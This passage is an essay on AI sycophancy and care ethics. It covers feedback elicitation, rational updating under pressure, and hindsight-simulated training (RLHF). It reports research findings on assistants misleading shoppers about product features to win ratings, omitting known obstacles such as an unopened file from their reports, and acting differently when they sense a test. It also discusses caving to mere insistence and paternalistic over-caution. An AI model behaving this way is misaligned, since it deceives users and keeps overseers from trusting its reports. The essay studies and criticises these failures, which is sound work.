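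The formula that amplifies flattery would suppress it just as well if correction earned a higher reward than agreement. With rewards of 1.0 for correction and 0.5 for agreement in the antibiotics example, training at β = 4 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

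## How an assistant can attend to the way its help is received

Before training can reward correction over agreement, someone has to find out when correcting the user helped her more than agreeing would have. She may be able to tell the assistant during the conversation if it asks, but often she won't know until she has acted on the advice, and sometimes only her doctor or her sister knows. Finding out always takes someone's time or reduces someone's privacy.

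### Asking during the conversation

An assistant that asks "Was this helpful?" will mostly get a polite yes. A question about the need itself works better. If the assistant has told a man to take two medicines four hours apart, it can ask what time he plans to take each one. If he says he'll take both with breakfast, he has misunderstood, even though he might have clicked the thumbs-up. Doctors do much the same when they ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words.

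The assistant can also make itself easier to correct by stating its assumptions. A pasta recipe that begins "I've assumed that everyone eats cheese" gives a vegan an obvious place to object. Don-Yehiya's experiments suggest this is worth doing, since users' complaints helped models fix faults they otherwise missed. But users had volunteered those complaints, or a model had simulated them, whereas someone who has to name a fault may invent one to be obliging.

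If the man with the medicines says only "thanks", the assistant has learned very little. This matters more when an assistant keeps a memory of its users. If it notes "he understood the timing" after a thank-you, it will carry a guess into later conversations. It would be recording something he told it if the note were "he plans to take one at eight and one at noon".

Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to take neutral answers as approval, so an assistant with serious doubts about a plan shouldn't hide them behind a series of friendly questions.

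Questions are also a burden. OpenAI found "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its GPT-5.1 Thinking model and includes it among the deceptive behaviours it tests for. An assistant that asks "Shall I go ahead?" when the user has just told it to go ahead hands the work back to him, even if the question seems considerate. A question at the end of every answer also keeps people talking, so engagement-seeking can look like attentiveness. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether any reply would change what the assistant does next. The man's plans for breakfast would change it, but someone who asks for the capital of Peru needs no follow-up.

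### Accepting a correction

Inviting correction is pointless if the assistant can't use it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* distinguishes two reasons a model might change its answer: the user merely insists that it is wrong, or the user supplies evidence. A good assistant would change its answer in response to evidence, but not mere insistence.

The researchers tested both on four small open models, with questions about common misconceptions, little-known subjects, factual claims and mathematics. When a model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned its answer 17% to 74% of the time on average, depending on the model. When a model had first answered wrongly and received a note with good evidence, it corrected itself 54% to 64% of the time. But when the user presented the same note as his own opinion, every model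 corrected itself less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points on average.

An assistant can sensibly give somewhat less weight to what users say, because people are often wrong. But anyone can check a worked solution to a maths problem line by line, whoever offers it. One model still corrected itself 76% of the time when the solution was presented as a reference note and only 52% when it was presented as the user's own thought. The care home staff Tronto describes make a similar mistake when they discount what residents say because residents lack expertise.

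Training against sycophancy can make this worse. Training one model to stand by its correct answers about factual claims made it give in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but also made it accept good evidence 54 points less often. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same kind of training on little-known subjects made the model give in 42 points less often and improved its use of evidence by 10 points. Training for both goals at once helped, though the two still didn't improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The parts of a model that drive these behaviours overlap a good deal, which may be why the behaviours are hard to separate.

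These models are far smaller than the ones behind leading assistants, and larger models may be better at making this distinction. Still, a company that measures only how often its assistant gives in could be pleased with a model that ignores users' objections.

### Saying what was left undone

A user can judge an assistant's help only by what she knows about it. Suppose a charity's treasurer asks an assistant to total last year's donations from four spreadsheets. One file won't open, so the assistant adds up the other three and delivers a neat report that doesn't mention the missing file. The treasurer thanks it sincerely, not knowing that the total is incomplete.

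OpenAI found a tendency of this kind in the models it released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models knew about these obstacles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats OpenAI's summary that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI's summary also says that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its reports to ordinary users may be less complete than the test results suggest.

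The tests don't show why the models leave out obstacles. Training on approval could encourage these omissions, as it taught Williams's booking assistant to hide a failed booking. Any reward for appearing to finish a task could also encourage them.

The treasurer also needed to be told, "The March file wouldn't open, so this total leaves out March." A thumbs-up would then be much better evidence that the assistant had helped, because she would know what she was approving, but she might be less likely to give one. A company that rewards thumbs-ups could therefore train the assistant to leave such problems unmentioned, unless it also rewards disclosing them.

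An assistant can disclose too much. If every report ends with twenty caveats, the treasurer will stop reading them and miss the one about March. The assistant should start with whatever would change what she does with the total.

### Judging help by what came of it

The user can't know how the advice will turn out, even from a frank account of the work. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that during training, a judge should score the assistant's help after seeing its consequences, or at least a simulation of them, instead of at the end of the conversation.

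Someone who rates advice straight away has to predict what will happen if she follows it, and the advice influences her prediction. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1 to her, and buying one without it is worth −1. If she thinks a certain television has an even chance of being 8K, her expected value from buying it is 0. If an assistant's assurances raise her estimate to 90%, the expected value rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, though the television hasn't changed. If her rating at this point serves as the reward, the assistant gains by making her optimistic.

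In RLHS, a model without access to the conversation simulates what happens after she buys. If it assigns a 10% chance that the television has 8K, the expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, whatever the assistant told her. A less accurate simulator might assign 30%, which gives −0.4. The assistant can't raise either figure by lying, so Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead her. The assistant could still learn to give bad advice, because a simulator that wrongly predicted the television had 8K would reward the assistant for recommending it.

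To test the method, they trained small chatbots to advise simulated customers about shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see the full details of each option, but the customer couldn't. Another language model played both the customer and the judge. When the judge rated conversations straight away, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' decisions fell. In one example, the chatbot trained on these immediate ratings claimed that two of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot that learned from hindsight told the truth.

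Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet, could ask about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and returns were the measure of regret. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, with less for overpaying.

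| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the top row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, the one trained with hindsight. Approval was better evidence of real value for that chatbot. Its immediate ratings correlated with real value, while the other chatbot's ratings showed no significant relation to it.

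Training on shopping also carried over slightly to other subjects. On a standard measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 0.685 for the original.

### What hindsight misses

Hindsight is easy to test in a shop, because the television has a specification and the customer knows what she needs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture situations that unfold in many stages. An apology to a sister, for example, might go badly on the day but save the relationship two years later.

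People in the experiment who bought nothing got no new information before they rated the chatbot again. Similarly, a woman whom an assistant talks out of taking a job never learns whether she would have enjoyed it. If follow-ups reveal failures but not missed chances, training on them could make an assistant too cautious.

The mathematics behind RLHS also treats a person's preferences as fixed. That is reasonable for a preference about screen resolution, but advice can change what people want and what they count as success. If an assistant persuades a man that his sister is cold, he may thank it a year later for helping him keep his distance. An assistant with a memory could influence his answer by reminding him the day before the follow-up how peaceful his life has become. Delayed judgements are harder to manipulate than clicks when later events can show that the assistant was wrong, but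 if the man and his sister never speak, he won't see any evidence against what it told him.

Real follow-ups will also miss some users who regret a decision. A company would still need a comparison group like the one in Luettgau's trial to tell whether the advice made a difference.

A longer horizon can also become an excuse for paternalism, justified by the gratitude a user is expected to feel later. An assistant trained to maximise a user's satisfaction a year from now might learn to nag him, or to withhold an option it expects him to regret.

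### Asking somebody else

Sometimes another person or a test can give a better indication than the user of whether an assistant's help worked. Suppose an old man follows an assistant's advice about his diabetes and likes it. A blood sugar test is a better guide than his opinion to whether the advice is controlling his blood sugar, but it can't show whether the diet is making him miserable. A nurse who sees the test result and talks to him can judge both.

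Tronto lets other people in the setting judge care when the person receiving it can't respond. Other people also have a claim to be heard when the help affects them. If an assistant helps a man write an apology to his sister, she knows better than he does whether it sounded like an apology.

But if a company asked the sister, it would reveal that her brother had discussed her with an assistant, and perhaps what he had said. For a woman who has asked how to leave a violent husband, a message to the wrong relative could be dangerous. So whenever the user can choose, he should decide whom to ask and about what. Often the assistant needn't contact anyone. The old man can type in his own test result, and the brother can talk to his sister and tell the assistant as much as he likes.

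Someone with advanced dementia may not be able to make that choice. A relative or clinician who already looks after him can then judge the help, but should still watch how he reacts to it. What that person stands to gain also matters. For example, a son who hopes to inherit may approve of any advice that keeps his father's spending down.

### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose a product that would combine several of these practices. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next answer. They think immediate preference remains a reasonable goal elsewhere, such as in coding and summarising. They define well-being as how a person's life goes over a longer period, not just how the person feels now. A woman in labour can be extremely happy despite great pain, and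 a man can enjoy smoking but despise the habit.

Their design depends on the answers to three questions that ordinary training settles by default: when to measure success, whose interests count, and how the assistant should behave.

They suggest that companies ask willing users, days or weeks later, about regret, clarity or progress towards a goal. Companies would first use the replies to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after researchers had validated them. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could help in larger studies. Judging one answer at a time can miss a pattern. Suppose a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but after several weeks the user may still be avoiding an honest look at the relationship.

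It is hard to train on results that arrive so late. The easiest method Anderson and colleagues describe rewards single answers for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. A company could also train a model to predict outcomes from part of a conversation. The hardest method collects real outcomes and favours the conversations that lead to less regret. The easier methods are more practical, but an assistant could learn to score well with the predictor without helping the user, just as it can with a preference model.

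An assistant in this mode would consider *who* else its help affects, as well as the current user's satisfaction. It would limit harm to people such as the sister in the quarrel, and protect the shared facts that people need to argue sensibly. Its developers would also check whether it affirms some groups of users and challenges others.

The user would choose how the assistant helps by giving it a role. A *concierge* does what he asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with him, and a *coach* challenges him when it matters. When the assistant disagrees, it gives a short reason based on the evidence or his own stated goals, and he can overrule it. It also watches for patterns such as lost sleep or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions. If it notices one, it might slow the conversation down, point it out and ask whether he wants a different role.

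A user who chooses a coach has asked to be challenged, so the assistant doesn't have to assume he needs it. This partly answers the worry about paternalism. Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings and labels can still steer people, and they want someone to audit those too. But a person who asks an assistant whether to shower or eat first may be the least likely to turn on a mode that questions this habit.

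Follow-ups also create records of private information. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can shape people's lives without any audit, and they ask for voluntary signals that collect as little data as possible. This criticism of current practice is fair, but a list of someone's regrets is much more sensitive than a list of their thumbs-up clicks.

A company might prefer to add the three roles as buttons without changing the model's training. Anderson and colleagues think this would be unstable, because a model that had learned to seek approval would keep tending to act against its role. They argue for the mode but do not test one, so it is not yet known whether people would choose it, keep using it and benefit.

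### What companies tell their assistants

Leading AI companies already tell their assistants not to flatter people or foster unhealthy dependence. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not because they feel compelled. The constitution also warns against sycophancy and against encouraging people to rely on Claude when this isn't in their interest.

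The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This test resembles Kittay's endorsement condition and shares a weakness with it, because Claude has to guess what the person would endorse.

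OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has similar rules. Under the October 2025 version, models should not flatter users or agree with them all the time, and should keep the facts the same however a user words the question. They should also respect people's ties to the real world and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

Such rules can guide a company's choice of rewards and tests, but writing them down doesn't ensure that models follow them. The Model Spec already contained its rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

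### Design work that starts from care ethics

Researchers who start from care ethics tend to look for the effects of help outside the conversation. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young adults in the United States with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression to imagine a chatbot for difficult situations. These included a quarrel with a parent or roommate and telling someone close to them about a mental health problem. Each participant picked two situations and arranged cards to show what the chatbot should do and what should be left to friends, family or professionals.

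Many of the roles participants gave the chatbot prepared them to deal with someone else. One participant told an AI how the other person usually reacted to important conversations so that it could suggest what to say and how to withdraw if necessary. Liu and Ishfaq conclude that chatbots should help people support one another and become more confident in handling their own emotions. They also warn that a chatbot may treat very different relationships alike, discourage people from giving support as well as receiving it, and leave the user with more of the work of maintaining relationships.

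This suggests that an assistant that helps a son prepare to talk to his father should later ask whether they talked, not only whether he liked the draft. But the study is weak evidence that users would prefer such an assistant, because participants imagined a chatbot rather than using one, and the scenarios told them in advance that it was there "not to take your side" or not to comfort them in place of other people.

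*The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal, applies Tronto's phases of care to social media. Platforms show people a lot of suffering but very little about whether anyone's efforts are relieving it. For the care-receiving phase, Kim and colleagues suggest making the effects of those efforts visible, along with any new needs. An assistant could do this on a small scale. If it helped a tenants' group write to the council about damp, it could keep the list of affected flats and ask in the spring which ones were dry.

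### Returning to the lunch business

The woman with the lunch-delivery plan intends to quit her job on Friday, so the assistant should start with the arithmetic. It can say that each lunch she sells for $9 appears to cost her $11, then ask whether the courier charges $4 for each lunch or for each trip.

Suppose she replies that the courier carries ten lunches for $4. Delivery then costs 40 cents a lunch, and she makes $1.60 on each. The assistant should admit it misread the cost and rework the plan. If she says only that the loss can't be right, it should check the sum and stand by it. A sycophantic assistant would back down in both cases, and one that had learned only to resist pressure might not back down in either.

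The assistant should also say what it hasn't checked, such as whether her food prices are current or whether enough offices want the lunches. That way, she won't thank it for research it didn't do. It can suggest that she show an accountant the two cost tables before Friday, which she can do without sharing the conversation.

She may still click the thumbs-down and close the window. In training, a company could show the judge a simulated outcome before asking which answer was better. A judge who had seen her savings run out would be unlikely to choose the praise. But the simulator has to calculate her finances correctly, and one trained on too many stories about successful founders might wrongly predict that she would succeed.

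If she has agreed to a follow-up, the assistant could ask a month later what each lunch cost and what she charged, which would be more useful than asking whether she was happy with the advice. If she dropped the idea, she can't say whether the business would have failed, but she can say whether she understood the loss before she decided. She might also have understood the loss, raised the price to $12 and gone ahead. The advice would then have met her need, even though her only response at the time was a thumbs-down.
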